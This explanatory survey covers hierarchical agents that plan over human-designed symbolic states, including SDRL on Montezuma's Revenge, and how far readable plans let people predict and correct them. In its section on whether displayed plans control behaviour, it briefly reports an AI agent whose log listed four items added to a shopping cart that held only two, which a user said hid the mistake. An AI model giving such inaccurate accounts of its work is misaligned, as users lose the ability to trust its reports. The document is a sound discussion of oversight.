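# Human-designed abstract states in hierarchical agents: what they make transparent and what they cost in flexibility

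## What is an abstract state, and who decides what it contains?

A hierarchical agent is a robot or program that makes decisions on two levels. The high level chooses subtasks, such as putting a toy in a box, and the low level carries out each subtask in primitive actions, such as small movements of an arm. The high level plans over an abstract state, a coarse description of the situation that treats many detailed states as the same, rather than over camera pixels or joint angles. People do something similar. In an example from *Active Exploration for Learning Symbolic Representations* (2017), someone planning a trip to the grocery store thinks about routes, traffic and whether the car needs gas, not about muscle contractions.

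### A robot, two toys and a dirty table

*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that shows what such a description leaves out. A robot arm must put every toy on a table into a box and then wipe the table. The order matters because wiping too early would sweep the toys away, but the toys' colour is irrelevant.

Suppose there are two toys, a duck and a car, and the duck is already in the box. With made-up measurements, the two descriptions look like this:

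| | Raw state | Abstract state |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | joint angles; fingers 8 cm apart | HandEmpty |
| Duck | patch of the camera image; position (0.62, 0.31) | InBox(duck, box) |
| Car | patch of the camera image; position (0.55, 0.44) | OnTable(car) |
| Table top | patch of the camera image with a brown smear | Clean(table) is absent, so it counts as false |
| Gap between car and box | 1 cm | no symbol |

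If someone slides the car ten centimetres to the left, its coordinates and thousands of pixels change, but the abstract state does not. This saves the planner a great deal of work and usually loses nothing. But the abstract state also has no symbol for the one-centimetre gap, and a gripper may need more room than that.

### States, values and skills

Most of the theory behind such agents uses the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for each possible next state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on what came before. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the total reward an agent can expect from $s$ onward if it acts as well as possible, where each further step into the future shrinks the reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The action value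 $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent takes action $a$ first:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

An abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each detailed state $s$ to an abstract state $\phi(s)$. Two detailed states can share an abstract state and still differ in value. For example, OnTable(car) holds both when a car is in the open and when it is right against a box, but the robot can finish in a few steps in the first case and has to move the box first in the second.

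Research on robot planning often uses a simpler special case. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) assumes that every action has a single known outcome and that the robot has a goal to reach instead of rewards to collect.

The low level usually consists of options. An option is a skill with three parts: a set of states where it may start, a policy that picks the primitive actions, and a condition for stopping. For the table-cleaning robot, picking up a toy is one option and pushing the box is another.

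### Predicates, grounding functions and operators

A predicate is a named true-or-false property or relation. OnTable(?toy) is a template with a blank in it. Filling the blank with a particular object gives a ground atom, such as OnTable(car), and each ground atom is either true or false in any given state. Silver and colleagues define the abstract state as the set of ground atoms that hold:

$$\phi(s) = \{\, p : c_p(s) = \text{true} \,\}.$$

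Here the grounding function $c_p$ is the program or classifier that takes the raw state and returns whether the atom $p$ is true or false. Any atom outside the set counts as false. This is usually called the closed-world assumption, as in *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025).

Grounding functions work in quite different ways. Wang and colleagues train a small neural network for each predicate on features that a vision model extracts from the image. Merler and colleagues ask a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) yes-no questions, so "holding bowl" becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?". Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, also question such a model but let it answer "unknown", which their system treats as false.

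Some predicates, which Wang and colleagues call derived predicates, need no classifier of their own. For example, the robot must make sure that no toy is on the table before it wipes, and it can determine this by checking the OnTable atoms for every toy.

An operator is a symbolic model of an action. It lists what must hold beforehand (the preconditions) and what changes afterwards (the effects). For picking up a toy, simplified to a single robot, it looks like this:

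```
PickToyFromTable(?toy)
   must hold before:   HandEmpty, OnTable(?toy)
   becomes true:       Holding(?toy)
   becomes false:      HandEmpty, OnTable(?toy)
```

A planner can apply an operator if all the operator's preconditions are in the current abstract state. It then removes the atoms that become false and adds the ones that become true. For example, picking up the car turns {HandEmpty, InBox(duck, box), OnTable(car)} into {Holding(car), InBox(duck, box)}. The planner chains such steps until the goal atoms hold. Even a small world can have many states to search. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy kitchen with one robot, one pizza, one book and four locations that has 600 possible abstract states.

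Operators and options describe the same skill in two ways. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022) explains that an operator's preconditions correspond to the states where the option can start, and its effects to the states where it ends. This still leaves many choices about which conditions to include. A pick operator in *VisualPredicator* (2024) requires the gripper to be open and also the block to be clear. The one in Garrett and colleagues' kitchen example requires the robot to be at the object's location. Neither "clear" nor "at the location" appears in the toy operator above, although all three operators describe a robot picking something up.

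### Why a valid symbolic plan can still be impossible

The bookkeeping contains no geometry. HandEmpty and OnTable(car) both hold, so the operator applies, whether or not the fingers fit into the one-centimetre gap.

The assumption that such things never matter is called downward refinement. A two-level hierarchy has this property if every plan that solves the problem at the high level has some detailed version that solves it at the low level. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) credits the idea to Bacchus and Yang and adds that it can rarely be guaranteed in real planning problems. Shakey, one of the first mobile robots, depended on it. According to Garrett and colleagues, it planned over abstract actions, such as which room to enter, then planned the motions, and could not find a different abstract plan if the motions turned out to be impossible.

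The failures have ordinary causes. Three objects may not fit into the box the plan assigns them to, or the grasp that gets an object off a shelf may not work for setting it down on the stove, and there may be no free surface where the robot could change its grip. Both examples come from Garrett and colleagues. *Kinodynamic Task and Motion Planning using VLM-guided and Interleaved Sampling* (2025) adds two more causes, obstacles in the robot's path and clutter around the target.

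Silver and colleagues therefore require much less. Downward refinement requires an operator to be achievable from every detailed state in which its preconditions hold. They require only that the operator's prediction come true from at least one such state, with one choice of continuous parameters (a particular grasp, say). They accept this very weak guarantee because learned abstractions typically lose critical geometric information.

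When an abstraction only weakly guarantees that a symbolic plan can be carried out, the planner must be able to recover from failed plans, usually through bilevel planning. An outer search produces a symbolic plan, and an inner search works through it one action at a time. For each action, the inner search samples continuous parameters, simulates the action, and checks whether the resulting abstract state is the expected one. If not, it samples again, and after too many failures it returns to the previous action. If it backtracks past the first action, it abandons the plan and the outer search supplies another. Some planners also record which combination of constraints failed, to skip later plans with the same flaw.

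All this repairs the plan but does not change the vocabulary, which is the full set of predicates available to the high level. The robot may well find by chance that it can push the box away from the car first, but only because somebody gave it a PushBox operator. It still has no symbol for "too close to grasp", so it cannot rule out the bad plan before trying it.

Plans can also fail during execution, when a skill does not do what its operator predicts. The table-cleaning robot takes a new image after each action and recomputes the atoms. If the gripper missed the toy, Holding(toy) is false and the robot makes a new plan.

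### Three sources of symbols

For most of the field's history, people wrote the abstract state by hand, and *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) still describes this as typical. For each new domain, an engineer has to design the predicates, the operators, and the samplers that propose continuous parameters. Silver and colleagues call this reliance on engineers a crucial bottleneck.

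The second source is an algorithm. In one line of work, it derives the symbols from the robot's skills. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015) relies on a proof by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez that planning with a given set of options requires symbols only for where each option can start and where it can leave the agent. In the simplest case, where each option ends in the same set of states regardless of where it started, $n$ options need $2n$ symbols, and no person has to name them.

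Silver and colleagues search for predicates instead. In a block-stacking task, their algorithm starts with On and OnTable, the two predicates it needs to state goals. It generates candidates from a small grammar and repeatedly adds the one that most reduces estimated planning time, using 50 to 200 demonstrations to make the estimate. The learned predicates have labels such as P1 and P2. The researchers examined four of them afterwards and interpreted them as Holding, NotHolding, HandEmpty and NothingAbove. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) also invents predicates from demonstrations, using neural networks as the classifiers.

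The third source is a language model, which proposes predicates in words. Athalye and colleagues show a vision-language model the images from a demonstration and the name of each action, then ask which atoms might matter. A program discards proposals that mention objects not in the scene, replaces particular objects with placeholders, and removes duplicates. A search like the one above then keeps the useful predicates. For wiping a table, one invented predicate is NoObjectsOnTop(?table), which is close to what a human engineer would have written. The predicates in *SkillWrapper* (2025) come with plain-English descriptions, such as that the gripper is visibly not holding any object.

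Wang and colleagues combine the second source with the third. The language model proposes a predicate and a pattern of change. HandEmpty, for example, should become false when the robot picks up a toy, become true when it puts the toy in the box, and stay the same when it pushes the box. A neural network then learns to produce outputs that follow this pattern across the demonstrations, without any labelled images. It therefore learns the predicate's content from the pattern rather than from the name. If the network cannot fit the pattern, the language model receives the error score and revises its proposal. Names mainly help this search go faster. When the researchers removed the names of the actions and the known predicates from the prompt, learning took about three times as long, but success on new tasks barely changed (91.9% against 92.3%, averaged over three simulated domains).

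In each of these methods, people still help decide what the abstract state contains. Silver and colleagues supply the goal predicates. Athalye and colleagues begin their table-wiping task with WipedOffTable, InsideContainer, Holding and HandEmpty. Wang and colleagues supply the goals, the fixed properties of objects and the complete set of skills, and they point out that an invented predicate's quality depends on those skills. Goals, at least, probably have to come from people, since somebody has to tell the robot what to do in terms it can check.

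*TANDEM* (2026), a system in which a person and a robot share a task, makes the division of authority unusually explicit. A language model splits a request into phases. The robot's phases may use only the predicates On, Holding and HandEmpty. The model may invent further predicates, each with a description of what must be visible in the camera image, but any phase that needs one goes to the human. If part of the request fits no predicate, the model must list it as "unrepresented", give the reason, and leave it out of the plan.

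When people choose the names of abstract states, an observer can follow the agent's plan. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, contrast the forces at a robot's joints, which are very hard to interpret, with steps like "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct. But these names also limit the agent to distinctions that its designers foresaw. A learned abstraction avoids this limit, but it need not match any human word. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, says a good abstraction should preserve near-optimal behaviour, be efficient to learn, and reduce planning or learning time, but does not require it to be legible. Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the danger of a rigid design with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves the agent a lot of learning but fails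 on a door that sticks and needs an odd push and jiggle. Similarly, an agent whose abstract states include Open(door) and Closed(door) but not Stuck(door) cannot distinguish a stuck door from one that is merely closed.

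## How are human-written symbols built into an agent that learns?

A person who has written down Open(door) and Closed(door) still has to connect these symbols to an agent that receives pixels and learns by trial and error. Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning (*SDRL*; Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) is a complete method for doing this. It combines symbolic planning with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards. Other methods have long since surpassed its scores, but it is simple enough to follow from the expert's rules down to the pixels.

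The main test was the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game. The player has to climb down ladders to fetch a key, worth 100 points, and then reach and open a door, worth 300. Even the best route takes more than 200 primitive actions, so an agent that begins by pressing buttons at random almost never finds a reward. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values from the screen, frequently scored 0.

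### From rules to skills

The expert writes down which objects and properties matter and how actions change them. For this room, Lyu and colleagues chose six locations: the middle platform, the right door, the spot to the left of a rotating skull, the lower left ladder, the lower right ladder and the key. The description also records whether the player has the key. The original rules use a logical language. Rewritten in the style of the toy operator above, one of them would look roughly like this:

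```
MoveToKey
   must hold before:   At(lowerLeftLadder)
   becomes true:       At(key), HasKey
   becomes false:      At(lowerLeftLadder)
```

SDRL's grounding function, $F(z, s)$, checks a whole symbolic state $z$ at once against a screen image $s$. To determine whether the player has picked up the key, for example, it can check whether the rectangles around the player and the key overlap.

Each step from one symbolic state $z$ to the next, $z'$, then defines an option. The option can start wherever $F$ finds $z$, and it stops wherever $F$ finds $z'$:

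$$I = \{\, s : F(z, s) = \text{true} \,\}, \qquad \beta(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(z', s) = \text{true} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This settles two of the option's three parts. A deep Q-network has to learn the third, the policy. It trains on an intrinsic reward, which the system generates for itself:

$$r_i(s') = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } \beta(s') = 1 \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

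Here $b$ is a bonus for completing the subtask and $r$ is the reward from the environment. In the game, $b$ was 1, and $r$ was −1 when the player lost a life. The agent therefore gets useful feedback as soon as it reaches the next ladder, long before it reaches the key.

### Searching for a better plan

Nobody knows in advance which subtasks the networks can learn. After a round of practice, the system computes a subtask's success rate $\epsilon$ over the previous 100 episodes and scores the subtask $g$ accordingly:

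$$r_e(z, g) = \begin{cases} -c & \text{if } \epsilon < 0.9 \\ r(z, g) & \text{if } \epsilon \ge 0.9. \end{cases}$$

The term $r(z,g)$ is the reward that the subtask collects from the environment, and $c$ is a large penalty. In the game, $c$ was 100, and $r(z,g)$ was −10 to encourage short plans. (Presumably the −10 applied only to subtasks that earn no points, since otherwise the best plan would be to do nothing.)

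Climbing down a ladder earns nothing, but it brings the key within reach. To give such subtasks credit, the meta-controller, the part of the system that evaluates subtasks, learns two numbers for each one. $R(z,g)$ is the subtask's relative long-run value, and $\rho(z,g)$ is its gain:

$$R(z,g) \leftarrow r_e - \rho(z,g) + \max_{g'} R(z',g'), \qquad \rho(z,g) \leftarrow r_e + \max_{g'} R(z',g') - \max_{g'} R(z,g').$$

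The arrow means that the left side moves part of the way towards the right side. A subtask has a high gain if it yields a high reward or leaves the agent in a better state than before.

The planner adds up the gains along a plan $\Pi$ to get the plan's quality, and its next goal is simply to beat the plan it has just tried, $\Pi_t$:

$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_i \rho(z_i, g_i), \qquad \text{next goal: } \text{quality} > \text{quality}(\Pi_t).$$

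The goal does not refer to a key or a door. Untried subtasks start with a very high gain, so the planner tends to include them. The agent practises the new plan's subtasks, the meta-controller scores them, and the planner searches again until it can find no better plan.

### One room of Montezuma's Revenge

The grounding function turned the expert's rules into 13 subtasks. The agent learned ten of them and used seven in its final plan:

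```
middle platform → lower right ladder → lower left ladder → key
→ lower left ladder → lower right ladder → middle platform → right door
```

Over ten runs, the agent found a way to the key after about 0.5 million samples and settled on the full 400-point plan after about 1.5 million. The baseline was a hierarchical deep Q-network (hDQN), whose high level picks an object on the screen as the next target. After about 2.5 million samples, it still could not reliably score 400. But Roderick, Grimm and Tellex (2018) point out in *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* that people had also picked hDQN's targets by hand. The test therefore compares two ways of using human knowledge and cannot measure how much that knowledge helped.

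The three subtasks that the agent never learned suggest that the choice of locations mattered a great deal. Each combines two steps of the final plan that the agent could learn separately: from the lower right ladder straight to the key, from the key straight back, and from the lower right ladder straight to the door. If the expert had not named the lower left ladder, the only other route to the key would have led past the skull, and the agent did not retain that skill. Its success rate reached 0.9 and then fell back to 0, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to unstable network training (they still count it among the ten). The list contains no other route back from the key.

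Programs without hand-written symbols have since gone far beyond 400 points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) introduced Go-Explore, which keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. It groups similar situations into cells, and in its basic form a cell is little more than a shrunken screen image. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game at once. When a copy fails, they replace it with a clone of the copy with the most points or, in a tie, the one in the least familiar situation.

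| Player | What people specified about the game's states | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| SDRL | six locations and the key, with rules | 400 (first room only) |
| Average human | – | 4,753 |
| Go-Explore, basic form | nothing | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | which states count as failures | 196,312 |
| Go-Explore with chosen features | room, coordinates, level and keys | 1,731,645 |

The last row again uses a human-designed abstract state, but without rules for moving between cells. This state raised Go-Explore's score about fortyfold, past the human world record of 1.2 million. *TopoExplore* (2026) still defines its cells for Montezuma's Revenge by level, room, keys and position. So an agent no longer needs hand-written symbols to play the game well, but a good choice of symbols can still help a lot.

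SDRL's main strength was that it needed little data. Mhammedi and Cohan used 400 million frames for each search, and training the final player took far more. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), an exploration method without symbols needed about 20 million steps to reach a non-trivial score, and an older one needed 50 million. These comparisons overstate SDRL's advantage, since it had to master only one room and its designers had described that room in advance. But both Go-Explore's search and Mhammedi and Cohan's depend on restoring the game to an earlier saved state, which is rarely practical with a physical robot.

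### A plan that changes with the rewards

A second test, on a 5 × 5 grid with a taxi, shows what the open-ended goal adds. Lyu and colleagues compared SDRL with PEORL, an earlier system that also plans with hand-written symbols but has the fixed goal of delivering the passenger. The agent lost 1 point for each move, earned 50 for a delivery, and could earn 10 once by collecting a coupon in one corner. Every 2,000 episodes, the researchers reduced the delivery reward by 5 points.

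For the first seven reward levels, the best plan was to pick up the coupon and then deliver the passenger. SDRL and PEORL both found this plan, although SDRL took longer at first because it had to discover that deliveries were rewarded. At the eighth level, the reward for a delivery was only 15, and the best plan was to collect the coupon without delivering the passenger. SDRL switched to this plan, but PEORL kept making deliveries. A third system, a standard method for adapting to changed rewards, had never learned to collect the coupon and did not change its plan either.

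Removing the goal therefore made the agent more flexible without changing its symbols. But SDRL could switch to the coupon only because its symbols could represent the coupon. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on what the designer wanted. A taxi company that cares about its passengers would prefer PEORL, which keeps to its goal, or would have to include the passengers' interests in the rewards.

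### What the optimality theorem covers

Lyu and colleagues prove that if the meta-controller's learning converges, the search ends exactly when an optimal plan exists, and the plan it ends with is optimal. The proof is short. Write $M(z)$ for $\max_g R(z,g)$. At convergence, every gain equals $r_e(z,g) + M(z') - M(z)$. When the planner adds up the gains along a plan from $z_0$ to $z_n$, the values of all the states in between cancel:

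$$\text{quality}(\Pi) = \sum_i r_e(z_i, g_i) + M(z_n) - M(z_0).$$

All plans start in $z_0$, and the proof assumes that they end in states where no option is available, so the last two terms are the same for every plan. Ranking plans by quality is then the same as ranking them by total $r_e$. The search could go on forever only if some loop of states had a positive total $r_e$, because the planner could then always improve its last plan by repeating the loop.

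"Optimal" here means having the highest total $r_e$ among the plans that the vocabulary can express. In Montezuma's Revenge, the optimal plan was worth 400 points because the expert's locations ended at the first room's door. Further training could not have produced a plan for the second room.

The total also depends on the penalty $c$. A subtask counts as bad if the particular network used fails to learn it, even if a different network could have, and the theorem still holds. Convergence is only an assumption, and the skull skill gives some reason to doubt it, because a subtask's score jumps to −100 whenever its success rate falls below 0.9.

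### Are the rules easy to write?

For SDRL, Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that an expert can fairly easily write rules for a domain, even if the rules are inaccurate. They also assume that advances in computer vision have made it fairly easy to recognise objects and their properties.

They defend the first assumption by arguing that very different domains share most of their structure. A taxi driver and a treasure hunter both move between places, find objects there and use them, so an expert can adapt one description to the other by swapping the objects and adding a few rules. The rules can also stay coarse, because the networks learn the details. Lee, Katz and colleagues (2022) are less optimistic in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models*, noting that a domain can be hard to specify when it is complex or poorly understood. The failed long hops also show that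 a description can be too coarse for the networks to learn the missing details.

In Roderick and colleagues' earlier Deep Abstract Q-Networks, an expert supplies only the abstract states, and the agent discovers which states lead to which. For Montezuma's Revenge, the abstract state has twelve attributes: the player's location, the number of keys in hand, and one true-or-false entry for each of four keys and six doors. A location is a room plus one of nine squares within it. The agent begins with no high-level actions. It explores from each abstract state, and whenever it reaches a new one, it adds that transition as a subtask to learn.

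Choosing the symbols takes some thought. Suppose an impassable wall divides room A, so that one side connects to room B and the other to room C. If the abstraction has a single symbol for room A, an agent that goes from B to A on one occasion and from A to C on another wrongly infers that it can get from B to C. To prevent this, the expert has to give each side of room A its own symbol.

The agent completed a toy version of the game with 24 rooms, while two methods without hand-written symbols failed. In the real game, it found six of the 24 rooms in 50 million frames (a single run), while an agent rewarded for novelty found 15. The novelty-rewarded agent benefited because a player who dies returns to the start still holding the key, so it could get the key to the door by dying. With only one life, the novelty-rewarded agent never left the first room, while the abstraction-based agent carried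 the key back and again reached six rooms.

The six rooms were the only ones a player can reach without crossing a timed trap, such as a bridge that disappears and reappears over lava. Roderick and colleagues explain that a discrete abstract state cannot easily represent such timing. The agent also never got across by chance, so it never learned that anything was on the other side. Hand-written rules would probably have helped with the second problem, because a rule can name a room that the agent has not yet visited.

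Leaving a detail out of the abstract state does not always do such damage. Lee and colleagues tested their system on grid worlds with keys, locked doors and balls. Their planner could not represent the balls, the agent's exact position, or whether a door was closed, but in the larger worlds their method was the only one that made consistent progress. Within a room, a low-level skill can learn to handle obstacles and exact positions. The timed traps were different because the skill could not start learning to handle them.

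Their system also gets more out of each rule. In SDRL's formula, an option leads from one complete symbolic state to another. Lee and colleagues instead derive an option directly from an operator $o$ with preconditions $\text{pre}(o)$ and effects $\text{eff}(o)$. With $\phi(s)$ again for the abstract state, the option can start and must stop in

$$I_o = \{\, s : \text{pre}(o) \subseteq \phi(s) \,\}, \qquad \beta_o = \{\, s : \text{prv}(o) \cup \text{eff}(o) \subseteq \phi(s) \,\},$$

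where $\text{prv}(o)$ contains the preconditions that the operator is supposed to leave unchanged. A single skill for walking through a door then serves whatever the agent happens to be carrying. The agent also pays a penalty for every fact it disturbs that the operator should have left alone, so it learns not to lose its key on the way.

Rules are worth writing when the tasks keep changing. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) gave an agent a symbolic model of an office and trained a skill for each observable event, such as getting coffee, getting mail or reaching the office. For a new task, a person states only the goal, such as having both coffee and mail in the office. A planner works out the steps, leaving their order open where it does not matter, and the agent learns to choose among the skills that advance the plan. Once the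 skills were trained, the agent found good policies for unseen tasks in very few training steps. Most of the alternatives needed up to ten times as many to match even a simpler method that followed one plan rigidly.

Lee and colleagues object that this system still needs a person to match planning actions to skills and to adjust the match for new problems.

Language models, which already propose predicates for robots, can also write symbols for their own use. ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand while playing the test's games. Its notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and the order in which actions had to happen. Symbols that a model writes for itself may be hard for a person to read, as in the plan fragment "extend8 to3".

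### Is perception easy to build?

The experiments offer little support for the second assumption. Lyu and colleagues wrote custom algorithms to find the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in one room of a game whose graphics never vary, which is far from a general vision system. Other work starts with symbols that are already provided. *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, for instance, assumes access to predicates about space and touch for a robot that moves blocks.

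Direct access to the game's memory does not remove the problem. *TopoExplore* reads the room and the player's position from memory, but the two values change at different moments when the player enters a new room. The program therefore has to keep the old cell until the screen stops being black, or it would record a place that does not exist. It also detects doors by a hand-set colour.

Lyu and colleagues treat $F$ as an oracle and report no test in which it is wrong. Every part of SDRL depends on $F$, which determines where a skill starts, when it stops and earns its bonus, and whether an attempt counts towards the 0.9 threshold. If $F$ registered the key before the agent had it, the network would receive the bonus for stopping short, and the success rate would look perfect.

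## What do human-designed symbols let an observer see, and what stays hidden?

SDRL's final plan for Montezuma's Revenge is a list of places, so anyone who has seen the room can follow it without knowing how a neural network works. Lyu and colleagues present this interpretability as one of the method's two main advantages, along with its need for less data. They measured how much data the method needs, but they call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and support it with charts that show when the agent learned each subtask. They did not test whether the charts or the plan help anyone predict or correct the agent, so the case for transparency rests on an argument whose premises need checking.

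### What a reader can do with a plan

Suppose the table-cleaning robot, with the duck already in the box, displays this plan:

```
PushBox(box)
PickToyFromTable(car)
PlaceInBox(car, box)
WipeTable(table)
```

A reader can use the symbolic plan in ways that a list of joint angles would not allow in practice. They can predict the next subtask, such as going to the box once the robot holds the car. They can also veto or edit a step, for example by sending the car to a shelf instead. If something goes wrong, they can use the plan to narrow down the cause. For example, if Holding(car) is still false after the second step, the grasp failed, and they don't need to inspect the wiping skill. They can also check a rule, such as never wiping while a toy is on the table, by following the OnTable atoms through the plan.

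*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2015) assumes, based on psychological studies, that people interpret a series of actions as a series of abstract tasks. The more easily they can match tasks to the actions, the more explicable the plan is. A symbolic plan already specifies the tasks.

The reasons behind a plan stay hidden. *Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes making sense of a plan from explaining why the planner chose it. The plan above shows that the robot will push the box first, but not that an earlier plan failed in simulation because the fingers did not fit into the one-centimetre gap. A reader who sees no purpose in pushing the box might well delete that step.

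Spelled out, the argument for transparency has four premises:

1. Before it acts, the agent shows a plan written in named symbols.
2. The names mean the same to the reader as to the agent.
3. The displayed plan controls what the agent does.
4. The vocabulary covers everything the reader cares about.

If all four premises hold, someone who reads the plan knows in advance what the agent will do, in every respect that matters to them, and can stop or correct it. An agent that plans with predicates and operators easily satisfies the first premise. The other three can fail without changing the plan on the screen.

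### The case for a shared language

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems need symbols to communicate with people. They take no position on whether the systems need symbols for their own reasoning. They see two alternatives to communicating through symbols. People could learn to understand the system's internal representations, which the researchers call a poor way for us to design our own future. Or both sides could exchange raw data, such as videos, recorded movements, or images with the important regions highlighted.

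They accept that raw data is useful, especially for skills that are hard to put into words. But they argue that in longer tasks with explicit rules, it places an intolerable load on people, and they suspect that humans developed symbolic language to escape that load. For example, someone can advise the robot to keep wet toys out of the box in one sentence if they share a symbol for "wet". To convey the same preference by comparing recordings, the person might have to watch dozens of clips.

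The argument applies only to symbols that people already understand. A system that learns its own abstractions selects them for computational purposes, and the results "may not make sense to humans". The quoted paper gives the skill-based symbols of Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez as one example. Silver and colleagues could interpret four of their algorithm's predicates afterwards, but the method did not guarantee this.

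### Do the names mean the same to reader and agent?

Even an ordinary word can mislead an observer. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a system that turns a robot's map of a room into a simulation, and reports a study in which 93 people predicted whether various plans would succeed. In one task, the robot had to put a mug in a fridge. Someone with two hands can pick up the mug and then open the fridge, but this robot had one arm and its operator for opening things required a free hand, so it had to open the fridge first.

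The participants knew that the robot had one arm, yet they were up to 18% better at spotting plans with violated preconditions when they watched the simulation than when they saw only a video of the robot's map. The simulation made no significant difference for plans in which every step worked but the final result might be wrong. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that people read "PickUp" as the human action, but they did not test this explanation separately. The simulation could also display an error message when a precondition failed, which would help whatever the cause of the confusion.

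Language models that wrote plans for the same robot made similar mistakes, even though their instructions specified a single arm. A language model that checks plans for a person may therefore misread them in the same way the person does.

Part of the remedy is to show the whole operator, not just its name. A reader who sees that opening the fridge requires HandEmpty can find the error without simulation. But the agent must also apply each predicate as the reader understands it. If a classifier counts a table as clean when it detects no smear, Clean(table) can be true of a sticky table. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore want grounding functions to copy the user's understanding of each concept. They think labels from many paid annotators are good enough for everyday words, while specialised fields need examples from the people who use the terms. They expect some errors either way, and a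 symbol's meaning can also drift after the agent has learned it.

### Does the displayed plan control the behaviour?

In *HierarchiCraft*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) watched ten people use existing AI agents for tasks such as shopping and travel planning. The most frequent error was a mismatch between an agent's actions and its description of them. In one case, the agent's log listed four items as added to a shopping cart that contained only two. One participant complained, "It hid the mistake from me by saying conflicting information."

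Their own system, HierarchiCraft, is designed to prevent this by using the same structure for planning and display. Its planner is a hierarchical task network, a library of methods that each break a task into ordered subtasks if certain preconditions hold. The planner applies these methods until only primitive actions remain, producing a tree that the interface displays. A user can pause at any level, choose a different breakdown, edit a node or describe a new method in plain language. The system checks each change against the preconditions and the current state of the world, then stores it for future tasks without retraining a neural network.

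When a user edits the display, the plan also changes. This is a sound design for the third premise, but there is little evidence yet of how well it works. The abstract mentions a comparison with other agents, but the paper reports no results from it.

The tree also stops at primitive actions. In a physical robot, a learned skill may carry out each of these, and the symbols do not show the grip force or the path through the air. SDRL has the same limit. An observer can tell from its success rates that the agent lost the skill of reaching the skull, but cannot tell from the symbols what changed inside the network.

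*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a typed request into a robot plan that people can inspect and edit. Sometimes a request much like one that had worked earlier produced the steps in a different order, which left the robot's arm in a position from which it could not reach its target. Participants saw the failure but not its cause. After three trials, one was still confused about why the same request had worked only the first time.

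The link between words and movements is even weaker in many robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. In the hierarchical versions, a high-level model writes the current subtask in words, such as moving the green circle next to the green star, and a low-level model produces the movement. Developers usually train the two models separately, so training doesn't directly reward the robot for moving as its words describe.

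*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward. A scoring model is first trained on recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks and people's descriptions of each movement. It learns to give high scores to descriptions that match the image and the movement. The robot then generates several pairs of subtask and movement for the same situation. Training makes the high-level model more likely to write the subtask from the best-scoring pair and less likely to write the one from the worst. The low-level model does not change, so the robot learns to choose subtasks that suit its movements rather than to follow its subtasks more closely.

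The new training hardly changed how far the movements deviated from the recorded ones (the average error was 0.163, compared with 0.164 after ordinary training on people's descriptions). The subtasks shared fewer words with those people wrote (a common measure of overlap fell from 0.405 to 0.300), but a measure of similarity in meaning stayed almost the same. None of these figures measures whether the words and the movements agree, and no people judged the results.

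With descriptions written by people, the low-level model's error was 0.158, only slightly lower than with generated ones. Wulff and colleagues conclude that the generated subtasks are useful. But the low-level model also receives the image and the overall task, so the subtask may have little effect on its output. If so, the subtask shown on the screen would be a poor guide to what the robot does next, even if it sounds sensible.

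### Does the vocabulary cover what the reader cares about?

Suppose the table-cleaning robot carries out its plan exactly. It pushes the box aside, picks up the car, puts it in the box and wipes the table, but it grips the car so hard that the roof caves in. The final abstract state is still {HandEmpty, InBox(duck, box), InBox(car, box), Clean(table)}, as the planner predicted, and does not record the damage.

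Everything in the plan and the final state is true, including that the car is in the box. But the vocabulary has no predicate for damage, so a crushed car and an intact one have the same abstract state, and a reader who checks every atom after every step will find nothing wrong. The clean table and the list of completed steps may even make the reader less likely to look in the box.

A milder version of this came up in the experiments with *PerceptTwin*. To slice a vegetable, a robot had to hold a cutting tool and be near the vegetable. These preconditions did not involve people, so a plan could satisfy them while the robot used a knife next to someone. A second language model, which compared the simulated room before and after each plan, flagged the use of a knife near a person seven times. It could detect this because its description of the room included distances between objects, while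 a description limited to the skills' preconditions would have left out the person.

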